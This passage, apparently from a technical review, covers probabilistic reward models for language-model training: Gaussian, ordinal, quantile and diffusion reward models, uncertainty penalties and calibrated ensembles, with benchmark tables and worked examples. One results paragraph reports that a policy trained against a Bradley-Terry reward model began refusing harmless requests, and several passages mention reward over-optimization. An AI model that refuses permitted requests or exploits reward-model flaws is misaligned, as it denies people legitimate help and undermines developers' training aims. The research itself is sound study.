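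The scale of a Gaussian reward model is therefore not identifiable from comparisons. Bradley-Terry scores don't have this problem because the logistic function fixes the amount of noise, which sets the scale of the scores.

Multiplying everything by c doesn't change r² or which of two responses has the higher quantile, so r² and quantile comparisons are still usable despite the ambiguity. But a rule such as "send any response with a standard deviation above 2 to a human" would mean something different for each trained model. The scale also matters in reinforcement learning, where it changes the effective strength of the drift penalty.

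In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) fix the scale by adding labels on single responses. Each label shows whether the response's value is above a low threshold, τ₁, and whether it is above a high one, τ₂, which sorts responses into bad, normal and good. The chance that the value is above a threshold τ is Φ((μ − τ)/s).

One threshold would give only the ratio of μ − τ to s, but two are enough to solve for both μ and s. With thresholds at −1 and 1, if 84% of people place a response above the low threshold and 16% place it above the high one, the response has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2, because more people put the response in the top and bottom groups. If the thresholds are too close together, they give nearly the same information, and if they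 are too extreme, almost every response gets the same label.

The training loss is the Gaussian loss on soft labels plus 0.1 times the loss for predicting each response's group. Fang and colleagues prove that the estimated means and standard deviations approach the true ones as both datasets grow, at a rate that depends on the smaller dataset. In simulations where the group labels came from the true distributions, the method recovered both quantities. It still outperformed an ordinary Gaussian model when the researchers corrupted up to 40% of those labels.

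### Results with the thresholds

Fang and colleagues then trained reward models on four datasets in which several judges had voted on each pair. For the group labels, they used either the existing reward model Skywork or one of two DeepSeek language models that rated each response on six qualities such as accuracy and clarity. The table shows the RewardBench accuracy of their smallest models, which have about one billion parameters.

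| Training data | Bradley-Terry | Gaussian | With Skywork thresholds | With DeepSeek-V4-Pro thresholds | With DeepSeek-V4-Flash thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 44.7% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 55.6% | 58.6% |
| HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 73.5% | 72.7% |
| HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 65.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 71.5% |
| PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 70.6% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 70.3% |

The thresholds made the largest difference on MultiPref, where the Bradley-Terry and Gaussian models did worse than chance. They made almost no difference on PersonalLLM. Their effect also varied among larger models. With three billion parameters and MultiPref data, Skywork thresholds raised the Gaussian model's accuracy from 73.2% to 82.1%. With eight billion parameters and HelpSteer2 data, the plain Gaussian model scored 88.2%, and the three versions with thresholds scored between 87.6% and 88.8%. On PPE-P,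 a benchmark of human preferences, the best threshold version of the smallest model beat Bradley-Terry by at most 1.3 points on any dataset.

Without thresholds, a variance output does little for accuracy, because accuracy depends only on which response has the higher mean. The variance can only make the prediction less confident. Fang and colleagues report that Frick reached the same conclusion in a 2025 master's thesis, *Reward Modeling for Human Preferences*, where Gaussian models performed about as well as Bradley-Terry models.

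Fang and colleagues used the reward models trained on MultiPref to select responses and to train a language model, and they scored the results with a larger reward model, UltraRM-13b, instead of human judges. In best-of-n selection from up to 64 responses, the versions with thresholds did better than the others, and Skywork's did best. Selecting by a low quantile worked better than selecting by a high one. They then trained a small language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The plain Gaussian model and the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority votes soon led to worse responses, while the versions with thresholds remained stable. The Bradley-Terry model trained on soft labels did not collapse either, so a variance output alone does not seem to have prevented collapse.

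### What the thresholds inherit

The benefit may come more from the extra information in Skywork's labels than from fixing the scale. Skywork itself scores 93.1% on RewardBench, well above any model trained with its labels. A label marking a response as being in Skywork's top quarter is useful for training any reward model, including one with no variance. Fang and colleagues used these labels only for the Gaussian models. Using them as a second training target for a Bradley-Terry model would show how much the variance contributes, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

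The external judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scores 81.7% on RewardBench, while a three-billion-parameter threshold model trained on HelpSteer3 reached 83.8%. Human votes and the judge's labels evidently complemented each other.

Another result suggests that the thresholds add information. In the plain Gaussian model, the means and standard deviations were strongly correlated, and adding the thresholds weakened this correlation. Fang and colleagues think this is because the thresholds help the model separate quality from uncertainty. The scale ambiguity can't have caused the correlation, because multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same number leaves it unchanged.

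The unit also comes from the external judge. Fang and colleagues place the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the judge's scores, so the standard deviations are in Skywork's units for a model trained with Skywork and in units of a weighted ten-point rating for one trained with DeepSeek. Each scale is fixed, but the two aren't comparable.

More seriously, the theorem assumes that each group label is drawn at random from the same distribution of opinion as the votes, as it would be if a randomly chosen person rated the response. In the experiments with real data, a single judge assigns each response to one group. Suppose half of readers would call the pro-zoo essay good and half bad. Their ratings would vary widely. A single judge might call the essay normal because it is well written but one-sided, and that label pulls the standard deviation down. The votes can still pull it up,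 but the resulting standard deviation mixes disagreement among people with the network's difficulty in predicting one judge's label.

The real-data results measure only preference predictions and the quality of selected responses, so they don't show whether the standard deviations match the spread of human opinion. Human ratings would be a better source of thresholds. HelpSteer2 has at least three ratings for each response, and a developer could convert them directly into the three groups.

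### Measuring uncertainty by overlap

A model can also fix the scale internally by keeping Bradley-Terry's logistic noise and adding the Gaussian spread on top. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, do this, although their aim was to reduce over-optimization. Their preference probability is

P(A preferred to B) = E[σ(z)], where z is normal with mean μ(A) − μ(B) and variance s(A)² + s(B)².

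The rewards of the two responses vary, and for any particular gap z between them the judge chooses by the Bradley-Terry rule. The overall probability of the judge's choice is the Bradley-Terry probability averaged over z, and the training loss is the negative logarithm of this average. The average has no simple formula, so the training program estimates it from random draws of z. If both standard deviations are zero, this is an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

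Adding logistic noise separates the two cases that a plain Gaussian model can't tell apart. Means of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 give a probability of about 0.68, and doubling the means and standard deviations gives about 0.73. The results differ because the size of the logistic noise stays fixed, which sets a scale for the other values. It sets that scale poorly when the standard deviations are much larger than the noise, since the noise then hardly affects the result.

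Minimizing the loss narrows the distributions when the model already favors the response that the judge picked and widens them when it favors the other, since each change makes the judge's choice more probable. The variance therefore shrinks where the model predicts the labels well and grows where it doesn't, whether the cause is a careless judge, a lasting disagreement or a pattern that the network failed to learn.

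Sun and colleagues do not use the standard deviation directly as the measure of uncertainty. They argue that a standard deviation of 1 matters a great deal when the means of competing responses are 0.5 apart and hardly at all when they are 10 apart. Instead, they measure how much a response's distribution overlaps with those of other responses, using the Bhattacharyya coefficient:

overlap = √(2 · s(A) · s(B) / (s(A)² + s(B)²)) · exp(−(μ(A) − μ(B))² / (4 · (s(A)² + s(B)²))).

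The overlap between two distributions is 1 when they are identical and close to 0 when they are far apart. A response's uncertainty, u, is the average overlap between its distribution and those of many other responses. During reinforcement learning, the policy receives a reward of μ − λu, where μ is the response's mean score and λ is set to 10.

The measure counts lower overlap as greater certainty, which can give odd results. Suppose all other responses have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A new response with the same mean and standard deviation has an overlap of 1, the maximum. If its standard deviation rises to 3, the overlap falls to 0.77, so a less certain reward counts as more certain. If instead its mean rises to 4, the overlap falls to 0.14, and the penalty widens the difference between this response and an average one from 4 points to about 12.6. A response that earns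 an extreme score by exploiting a flaw in the reward model would therefore count as reliable. The penalty can help in that case only if the standard deviation also rises far enough to keep the overlap high.

The measure nevertheless behaved sensibly in tests. When Sun and colleagues reversed a growing share of the training labels, average overlap rose until half the labels were reversed and then fell, as it should, because a dataset with every label reversed is perfectly consistent. Overlap was also higher on mathematics, legal questions and text in Chinese and Japanese than on chat data that resembled the training set. The uncertainty estimates from two ensemble methods, which compare the scores of several reward models or several outputs of one model, showed neither pattern. The difference between datasets is harder to interpret, because the researchers measured overlap within each dataset,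 and a collection of responses of similar quality would get a high value even if the model scored every one correctly.

On RewardBench, the model's overall accuracy was 84.2%, compared with 82.9% for a Bradley-Terry model and 84.8% for the average score of five Bradley-Terry models. The researchers then used each reward model to train a language model with three billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini judged how often the trained model's answers beat those of GPT-4o, a much larger model.

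| Reward model | Highest win rate | Training step at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 49.1% | 640 |
| Five Bradley-Terry models, average score | 47.0% | 896 |
| Five Bradley-Terry models, lowest score | 50.3% | 896 |
| Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model | 54.7% | 960 |

Before this training, the language model won 14.6% of the time. The later peak suggests that the penalty delayed over-optimization. The Bradley-Terry policy had also started to refuse harmless requests, while the other policy still answered them. Penalizing the overlap worked better than penalizing the standard deviation. A λ of 0 gave roughly the Bradley-Terry result, so the penalty seems to be responsible for the gain. It needs tuning, however, because the policy failed to learn a stable strategy when λ was 50.

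It isn't clear that the penalty works by identifying unreliable rewards, given how the formula treats extreme scores. The penalty may also help by stretching the differences between ordinary responses and clearly better ones. Comparing the penalized reward with a Bradley-Terry reward stretched in the same way would help settle this.

### Letting the judges set the scale

When judges say how strongly they prefer a response, their answers supply a unit for the scores. Zhang and colleagues, who studied the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, trained a Gaussian model on every judge's graded answer. They draw a value for each of the two responses and sort the difference into categories. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant preference.

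These cut-offs fix the scale. With means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1, the model predicts ties 22% of the time. Doubling the means and standard deviations reduces this to 11%, although A's chance of having the higher value remains 0.76. The evidence for the scale comes from the people whose disagreement the model should represent, whereas Fang and colleagues use external thresholds. The values 0.5 and 1.5 are still arbitrary, and using them assumes that all judges use "slightly" and "significantly" in the same way.

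Zhang and colleagues compared this model with Bradley-Terry and with the original mean-and-variance loss on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. They measured accuracy and how well each model detected divisive pairs, meaning those on which judges' preferences diverged significantly. A pair's divisiveness score is high under the Gaussian models if the means are close and the standard deviations are large, and under Bradley-Terry if the score gap is small. They measured detection with AUROC, the chance that a divisive pair gets a higher divisiveness score than a pair on which judges agreed, so random guessing would give 0.5.

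| Model | Accuracy, MultiPref | Detection, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Detection, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Original mean-and-variance loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Zhang and colleagues' model | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |

A small gap between two responses' Bradley-Terry scores did not help identify divisive pairs. The new model matched Bradley-Terry's accuracy and detected disagreement slightly better than chance. On HelpSteer2, it would rate an uncontroversial pair as more divisive than a divisive one 42% of the time.

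The original loss's poor accuracy conflicts with the results of Siththaranjan and colleagues and Fang and colleagues, who both found that Gaussian models trained on plain choices did about as well as Bradley-Terry. Zhang and colleagues trained on each vote separately, including contradictory votes on the same pair, which may be harder to fit with this loss. Their own model differs by using ties and strength ratings and by allowing opinions of the two responses to be correlated, so we can't tell from the comparison which change mattered.

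### When opinions of two responses move together

The original loss assumes that the values of A and B are independent draws, which is often false when the same person judges both. Suppose ten readers rate response A at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, because some are easily pleased and others are not. Response B fixes a clumsy sentence in A, and each reader rates it half a point higher, so all ten prefer B.

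A Gaussian model with the correct mean and standard deviation for each response gets this badly wrong. The means differ by 0.5 and both standard deviations are 2.87, so the model predicts that B wins with probability Φ(0.5/4.06), or 55%. It treats the comparison as if one reader rated A and another rated B.

Training on the votes would correct the 55% but distort the standard deviations. Everyone picks B, so the loss falls as the distributions narrow or the means move apart. The model ends up with little spread relative to the gap between the means, even though opinions of each response range from 1 to 10. A standard deviation learned from comparisons therefore can't measure how much people's satisfaction varies. At best, it measures variation that affects which response they choose.

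The exact formula for the variance of the difference has another term:

s(A)² + s(B)² − 2ρ · s(A) · s(B),

where ρ is the correlation between people's opinions of the two responses. For the ten readers, ρ is 1, the variance is zero, and the model correctly predicts that B always wins. Zhang and colleagues include this term in training. They estimate ρ as the share of judges who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1, on the reasoning that people rate similar responses similarly. But if all ten readers notice the improvement and nobody calls a tie, the estimated correlation is zero, so the correction is missing where it would matter most. The estimate also requires votes on the pair, so the model has no correlation to use when it scores new responses.

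If the model assumes independence, sometimes no means and standard deviations can fit the votes. Suppose readers compare two pro-zoo essays and one anti-zoo essay, and everyone finds one of the pro-zoo essays slightly better written than the other. Half of readers prefer both pro-zoo essays to the anti-zoo essay, and the other half prefer the anti-zoo essay to both. Each pro-zoo essay wins 50% of its comparisons with the anti-zoo essay, so all three means must be equal. The model must then predict that readers split evenly between the two pro-zoo essays, although they all prefer the better-written one. Bradley-Terry fails in the same way. Giving each response a variance doesn't solve the problem of circular majorities either, because the response with the higher mean always gets more than half of the predicted votes.

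Because the bell curve is symmetric, a Gaussian model in the Pell Grant example has to give the information a lower mean than the alternative to match the votes, even though students benefit from the information on average. So even with a variance added, the model's mean does not represent the average benefit.

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, raise a related objection to all models that store a separate distribution for each response. These models don't record which people hold which opinions. Suppose items A and B are each worth 1 to one group of users and 0 to another, while C is worth 0 to the first group and 1 to the second. If the groups are equally large, all three items have the same distribution. But someone who receives A and then B gets a total of 2 or 0, depending on their group, while everyone who receives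 B and then C gets 1. The second sequence is therefore fairer, but the separate distributions don't show this.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues focus on robots and other systems that take many steps. They consider the problem harmless in the usual setting for language models, where the developer scores one response at a time and its risk depends only on its own distribution. That is correct once the distribution is known, but the problem still arises when developers learn the distribution from comparisons, because the same person judges both responses in each comparison. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues instead propose learning a set of complete reward functions, each of which scores every response from the point of view of one possible group. In the zoo example, one function could rank both pro-zoo essays above the anti-zoo essay and another could rank them below it, while both functions give the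 better-written pro-zoo essay a higher score than the other pro-zoo essay.

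## Predicting a full distribution of scores

A mean and a variance can't show whether readers hold a range of mild opinions or split into two opposed groups. Suppose twenty readers rate two essays from 1 to 9, one explaining how tides work and the other arguing for zoos.

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers of the tides essay | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
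| Readers of the zoo essay | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Both essays have a mean of 5 and a variance of 4, so a Gaussian reward model with the right mean and variance predicts the same distribution of scores for both. It predicts that about 23% of readers will rate each essay a 3 or lower. The true figures are 25% for the tides essay and 50% for the zoo essay.

Comparisons can in principle reveal the difference. Suppose judges compare each essay with reference texts whose values everyone agrees on. The tides essay wins 75% of votes against a text worth 3.5 and 25% against a text worth 6.5. The zoo essay wins 50% against each, because no reader values it between 3.5 and 6.5. In practice, opinions of the reference texts vary too, and the model has to learn them from the same votes.

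### A probability for each rating

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) presents a model that assigns a probability to each rating from 1 to 9. It resembles the ten-value categorical model of Siththaranjan and colleagues but needs no new output layer. Instead, a language model is prompted to rate a response, and its probabilities for "1" through "9" as the next word are used as the rating probabilities. The reward is the average rating under these probabilities.

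When a judge picks A over B, the loss is

−log Σₖ P(A gets k) · P(B gets less than k),

where the sum runs over the nine ratings. Suppose A gets a 5 with probability 20%, a 7 with 50% and an 8 with 30%, while B gets a 6 with 70% and a 7 with 30%. A comes out ahead with probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65, so the loss is 0.43. In the remaining cases, B wins 20% of the time and the two tie 15% of the time.

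The formula counts ties as losses, which affects the shape of the distributions. Suppose every reader would give a 5 to both of the egg recipes that differ by a comma, and judges pick between them by coin flip. If the model gives both recipes a 5 with certainty, neither can win and the loss is infinite. If the model must give both the same distribution, it gets the lowest loss, 0.81, by spreading the probability evenly over all nine ratings. Therefore, recipes nobody has strong feelings about get the widest possible distribution. Counting ties as half a win, as Siththaranjan and colleagues do, would remove this effect.

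Comparisons also don't determine where on the scale a pair belongs. The loss is zero if A always gets a 6 and B always gets a 5, and also if A always gets a 9 and B always gets a 1. The paper proves that moving some of the chosen response's probability up one rating never raises the loss, and lowers it if the rejected response has some probability at the original rating. Training therefore tends to push chosen responses toward 9 and rejected responses toward 1.

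Coarse quality labels anchor the scale. A "bad" response should get 1–3, a "normal" one 4–6 and a "good" one 7–9. If the chosen response is good and the rejected one is normal, the simplest version of the loss rewards only combinations in which the chosen response gets 7–9 and the rejected one gets 4–6. Within those ranges, it does not favor a 9 over a 7. The final version, called region flooding tuning, widens the set of rewarded combinations so that higher ratings for the chosen response and lower ones for the rejected response still reduce the loss. Pairs without quality labels can use the original loss.

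For general data, GPT-4o labeled the quality of responses, and the researchers corrected some labels by checking math and coding answers. The model can learn from these labels how good a response is, but a single label per response can't show how much people's opinions of it vary.

### What the ordinal model improves

The researchers trained models of several sizes on about 130,000 comparisons. The table compares the best of these, which has 32 billion parameters, to GPT-4o used as a judge. PPE-C tests whether a model can pick correct answers, and RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness.

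| Model | RewardBench | PPE-P | PPE-C | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 67.1 | 57.6 | 73.8 | 71.3 |
| Ordinal model | 91.3 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 75.6 | 74.2 |
| Ordinal model with quality labels | 88.9 | 64.6 | 67.3 | 74.8 | 73.9 |

Most of the lead over other reward models probably comes from the language model and the training data. Switching to the Bradley-Terry loss while keeping both lowered performance by only 1.1–2.1%. The quality labels improved results on both PPE benchmarks but worsened them on the other two. They helped more consistently in a role-playing test, where human experts had assigned them. They raised the overall score on that test from 68.1 to 70.2, while a Bradley-Terry model that used the same labels to weight its comparisons scored 67.9.

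The ordinal model also seems to estimate its uncertainty better than the original language model. The researchers grouped the ratings into the three quality levels and measured the average gap between each model's confidence and its accuracy. The gap was 26.7 percentage points for the original model, 10.6 for the ordinal model and 5.2 for the ordinal model with quality labels. But the test treats one level, verified by GPT-4o and human reviewers, as correct for each response. If the verified level of the zoo essay is "normal", a model that is certain of "normal" gets a perfect score, although half the readers consider the essay bad and half consider it good.

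*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* claims that its model can represent disagreement, but it defines disagreement narrowly, as judges agreeing that A is better and differing only over, say, whether B is normal or bad. This definition leaves out readers for and against zoos, who disagree about which essay is better. *Z-Reward* (2026), which describes a reward model for generated images, defines its probabilities more explicitly, as the model's uncertainty about the score rather than the observed spread of annotators' opinions.

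### Learning quantiles from ratings

Ratings of single responses give more direct evidence of a distribution's shape than comparisons do, because each rating is a draw from that distribution. Quantile regression uses such ratings without assuming a bell curve or any other fixed shape. A model learns the 0.9 quantile, the value that 90% of ratings fall below, by minimizing a loss that adds 0.9 for each point a rating is above the prediction and 0.1 for each point it is below. Raising the prediction therefore reduces the loss until 90% of the ratings lie below it.

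A model that learns several quantiles can distinguish the two essays. The 0.45 and 0.55 quantiles are both 5 for the tides essay, but 3 and 7 for the zoo essay. The jump from 3 to 7 shows that opinion on the zoo essay is divided.

Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, brought quantile regression to reward models for language models. The model predicts 19 quantiles for each of 19 attributes, such as helpfulness, truthfulness and code style. A second network takes the prompt as input and outputs a weight for each attribute. It is trained on comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry loss on the average reward.

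Combining the attributes can produce disagreement about the overall rating that doesn't exist among readers. For each quantile, the model takes the weighted average of the attributes' values. Suppose half the readers rate a response 7 for helpfulness and 3 for safety, and the other half do the opposite. With equal weights, every reader's overall rating is 5. But the lower quantiles of both attributes are 3 and the upper quantiles are 7, so the combined distribution has peaks at 3 and 7. The method in effect assumes that a reader who gives a high rating on one attribute gives high ratings on all of them.

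The ratings determine the shape of each attribute's distribution. Its spread includes differences in quality between responses that the network can't tell apart, as well as any disagreement about a single response. Dorka leaves training on conflicting ratings of the same response to future work.

The evidence from this early model is mainly about accuracy. The model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, compared with 90.8 for ArmoRM, a similar model that predicts a single value for each attribute. Dorka suggests that the distributional model handles conflicting labels better, but a 0.4-point difference is weak support for that.

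In a second experiment, Dorka trained a language model to maximize the average of −e^(−λr), which penalizes low rewards r heavily. The low quantiles rose further than under ordinary training, and the average reward was about the same. However, Dorka used the same reward model for training and evaluation. The penalty also doesn't specifically target divided opinion. With λ = 1, it ranks the tides essay below the zoo essay, largely because one reader gave the tides essay a 1.

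### Drawing possible ratings from noise

A diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators, can represent a distribution by producing samples from it. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, use one to produce ratings. During training, they take a real rating r and mix it with noise:

noisy rating = √a · r + √(1 − a) · ε,

where ε is a draw from a standard normal distribution and a sets the mixture, from almost pure rating near 1 to almost pure noise near 0. A small network sees the noisy rating, the noise level and a language model's representation of the text. It learns to predict ε, and the loss is the squared error.

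To rate a new response, the network starts with pure noise and, over ten steps, removes the noise it predicts. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 possible ratings. After training on many ratings of the zoo essay, the network should produce values near 3 about half the time and values near 7 the other half.

The main version learns from 569,000 examples with ratings on up to 19 attributes. As with quantile regression, the ratings determine the shape of the predicted distribution, and its spread can include differences between similar responses.

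Wang and colleagues also trained a version on 273,000 comparisons. Because these have no ratings, they assigned 0.5 to the chosen response and −0.5 to the rejected one, and added a Bradley-Terry term to the loss. The assigned ratings give the training data two peaks even when every judge is indifferent. Each egg recipe wins about half its comparisons, so similar recipes get 0.5 half the time and −0.5 the other half. Two peaks in this version's predictions are therefore poor evidence that judges fall into two camps.

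### A test against repeated human ratings

Wang and colleagues tested the main version on HelpSteer2 responses that several people had rated from 0 to 4, including the contested ones. This tests the predicted distribution much better than benchmark accuracy does. For helpfulness, raters differed by at least two points on 43.5% of responses, and their ratings formed separate clusters on 28.2%.

With so few raters, separate clusters often arise by chance. Suppose each rater is equally likely to give a 1, a 2 or a 3. Three raters will then produce both 1s and 3s but no 2s about 22% of the time, even though the underlying distribution has no gap.

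The researchers compared the model's distribution for each response with the human ratings in three ways. The Wasserstein distance is how far, in rating points, probability must move on average to turn one distribution into the other. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares of ratings at each score. The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence also compares these shares, using logarithms. The last two measures ignore how far apart the scores are, so if everyone gave a 4, they penalize a prediction of 3 as much as a prediction of 0.

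Of the three baselines, one used the overall distribution of ratings for every response, another used one bell curve for every response, and the third predicted a single value per response. Lower numbers are better.

| Prediction | Helpfulness: Wasserstein | JS | L1 | Correctness: Wasserstein | JS | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 0.804 | 0.215 | 0.907 | 0.846 | 0.251 | 1.006 |
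| Overall distribution | 1.030 | 0.231 | 1.012 | 1.019 | 0.224 | 0.994 |
| One bell curve | 1.032 | 0.254 | 1.054 | 1.024 | 0.252 | 1.052 |
| Single value | 1.032 | 0.254 | 1.407 | 0.995 | 0.415 | 1.386 |

The diffusion model did best on all three measures for helpfulness. For correctness, it had the lowest Wasserstein distance, but using the same overall distribution for every response gave better results on the other two measures. (Two of the single-value figures for helpfulness are identical to those for the bell curve, which may be a copying error.)

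These results don't show whether the model learned the shape of opinion or only its average. A model that predicts which responses people like will put its probability nearer to their ratings, even if it uses the same spread for every response. The obvious baseline to add is a separate mean for each response with one common spread. Even a perfect model can't bring the distances to zero. If people are split evenly between two ratings and only three of them rate the response, the expected L1 distance between the true distribution and their ratings is 0.5.

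The second test looked at whether the model predicted several separate peaks more often when people disagreed.

| Human ratings | Several peaks, helpfulness | Several peaks, correctness |
|---|---|---|
| At most one point apart | 37.6% | 37.6% |
| At least two points apart | 55.5% | 54.7% |
| Both low and high ratings | 63.2% | 62.0% |

Predictions with several peaks are associated with disagreement among raters, but too weakly to identify divisive responses reliably. For helpfulness, the chance that raters differ by at least two points rises from 43% to about 53% when the prediction has several peaks. The peaks may also add nothing to a simple measure of spread, since a wide distribution with one peak would suggest disagreement too. Comparing the two would show whether allowing several peaks is useful.

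### Accuracy at the cost of the distribution

The diffusion model's default settings increase its accuracy, but its samples don't follow the distribution it learned. At each step, the network predicts the noise once with the text and once without it, and the program multiplies the difference by a guidance factor. A factor of 1 samples from the learned distribution. The default of 7 exaggerates the effect of the text, which raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, from 57.6% to 65.6%. Removing the noise in 100 steps instead of ten lowered accuracy to 49.4%, even though smaller steps should make sampling more precise.

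The main version of the diffusion model averaged 66.2 across six benchmark scores, compared with 62.3 for ArmoRM, which used the same training data. Part of that lead seems to come from comparing two different kinds of scores on RMB. The diffusion model's 78.0 covers only pairwise comparisons, while ArmoRM's 64.6 matches the overall score that *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* lists for it. ArmoRM's two pairwise scores in that paper average 72.5. Using that figure would reduce the overall lead from 3.9 points to about 2.5. The best ordinary reward model in the comparison, which trained on far more data, averaged 76.9.

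### Matching the share of people

Another way to represent disagreement is to learn several complete reward functions. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, by Halpern and colleagues, proposes weighting the functions so that the total weight of those that score response A above response B matches the share of people who prefer A. If 73% of people prefer A, functions with a combined weight of 0.73 should score A higher. The paper calls this pairwise calibration and measures the error as the average squared difference between the combined weight and the share of people. The functions are meant to differ because people disagree, whereas in other ensembles every model is trained toward the same scores and differences between them are taken as a sign of limited data.

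Like the sets of reward functions that Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues propose, such an ensemble can represent patterns that a separate score distribution for each response can't. Two equally weighted functions, one for each side of the zoo debate, correctly predict an even split between opposing essays and a unanimous vote for the better-written of the two pro-zoo essays. Three functions can also reproduce the circular majorities that Bradley-Terry can't represent, if each function copies the ranking of one of the three people in that example.

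Halpern and colleagues prove that a small ensemble of reward functions can approximate the share of a population that prefers one response to another. Suppose we pick k people at random and give each one's reward function a weight of 1/k. If a share p of the population prefers response A, the share in our sample has a variance of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Some set of k functions must therefore have an average squared error of at most 1/(4k). With 25 functions, this bound is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of ten percentage points.

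Finding such functions is harder, because developers see votes rather than people's reward functions. Even with one prompt and exact vote shares for every pair, no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated ensemble, assuming P ≠ NP. The researchers therefore build the ensemble one model at a time. They train the first model on the vote shares, and each later one on the difference between those shares and the current ensemble's prediction. After adding each model, they adjust all the weights.

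The paper also proves that developers can remove functions with extreme views without losing too much calibration, but the guarantee is weak at realistic values. Suppose the ensemble's error is 0.01 and the best single function disagrees with a randomly chosen person 16% of the time. One version of the theorem guarantees only that functions disagreeing more than 88% of the time together have at most half the weight. Removing them could raise the error to as much as 0.36.

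### A low bar for small ensembles

Halpern and colleagues trained ensembles of up to eight models on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, PersonalLLM and a dataset of Reddit summaries. They compared the ensembles with the best possible single function that must choose one response in each pair. If 75% of judges prefer A, that function's squared error on the pair is (1 − 0.75)², or 0.0625. Ensembles of two to four models had lower errors than the single function on all four datasets, and the improvement leveled off at about six models.

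This comparison is easier to win than it sounds. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model can predict 75% for such a pair, but the comparison doesn't use its probabilities. Predicting 50% for every pair would also beat the best single function whenever the average majority is below 75%, because the difference in squared error is 0.75 minus that average. The average majority is 63% on MultiPref and 74% on HelpSteer2. Two functions with opposite rankings and equal weights always predict 50%, so they could win the comparison on either dataset without learning anything about people.

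The results on PersonalLLM and the Reddit summaries are more informative, since the average majorities are 76% and 84%. PersonalLLM suits the method particularly well because its judges are reward models. The experiments therefore provide some evidence that the method predicts better-calibrated vote shares, but a Bradley-Terry model trained on soft labels would be the right comparison.

The models in each ensemble also ranked responses differently from one another when the researchers gave them 100 responses to each of 50 prompts. An ensemble needs such differences to represent different views, but they don't show that any model matches a real group. MultiPref identifies the judge behind each vote, so researchers could use it to test directly whether one person's votes tend to follow the same function across prompts.

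The vote shares determine how much total weight must fall on each side of a pair, but not which views the same people hold. They also don't separate disagreement from judgment noise. If everyone chooses between the egg recipes by coin flip, half the weight must still go to functions that prefer one recipe and half to functions that prefer the other, so the ensemble represents indifferent people as two groups with opposite preferences.

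A reward model can be perfectly calibrated on every pair and still be wrong about people's favorites. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Both populations split evenly on every pair, so the same ensemble can fit both perfectly. But B is nobody's favorite in the first population and the favorite of half the people in the second. Asking judges to pick the best of all three responses would distinguish the two populations.

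## Estimating uncertainty from limited data

The distributions in the last two sections mostly describe how opinions of a response vary. A reward model can also be uncertain because it was trained on too few relevant comparisons. This can happen even if each response has a single true reward, since a finite number of votes only gives an estimate of it.

In a tournament, the likely error is easy to calculate. Gao, Shen and Zhang (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, study the scores of players who have had many matches. Their result implies that the standard error of a player's score, which is the typical size of its error, is about

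1 / √(sum of p(1 − p) over the player's matches),

where p is the player's chance of winning each match. Against equally strong opponents, 100 matches give a standard error of 0.2. The chatbots on the leaderboard with 26,000 matches per model would have standard errors of about 0.012. A typical response in a preference dataset has had one match. The formula then gives 2, which is larger than most score gaps of interest, and the approximation behind it no longer holds.

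Reward models get around this by learning from similar responses, so their uncertainty should depend on how much similar text they have seen. Gaussian processes, an older kind of model, do this explicitly. They assume that similar items have similar values, and they become less certain further from the labeled items. Simpson and Gurevych (2019), in *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds*, use them to predict which arguments people find convincing. For one person's preferences, the predicted probability is

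Φ((m(A) − m(B)) / √(1 + v(A) + v(B) − 2c)),

where m is the estimated value of an item, v is the variance of that estimate, and c is the covariance between the two estimates. This resembles Thurstone's formula, but v measures ignorance and shrinks as labels come in. If the estimates differ by 1 and are exact, the probability is 84%. If both variances are 1.5 and c is 0, it falls to 69%.

### Telling ignorance from split votes

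Ignorance pulls predictions toward 50%, and so do judges who disagree. One way to tell them apart is to train several models that all fit the data, called an ensemble, and compare their predictions. The comparison uses entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable a vote is:

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p).

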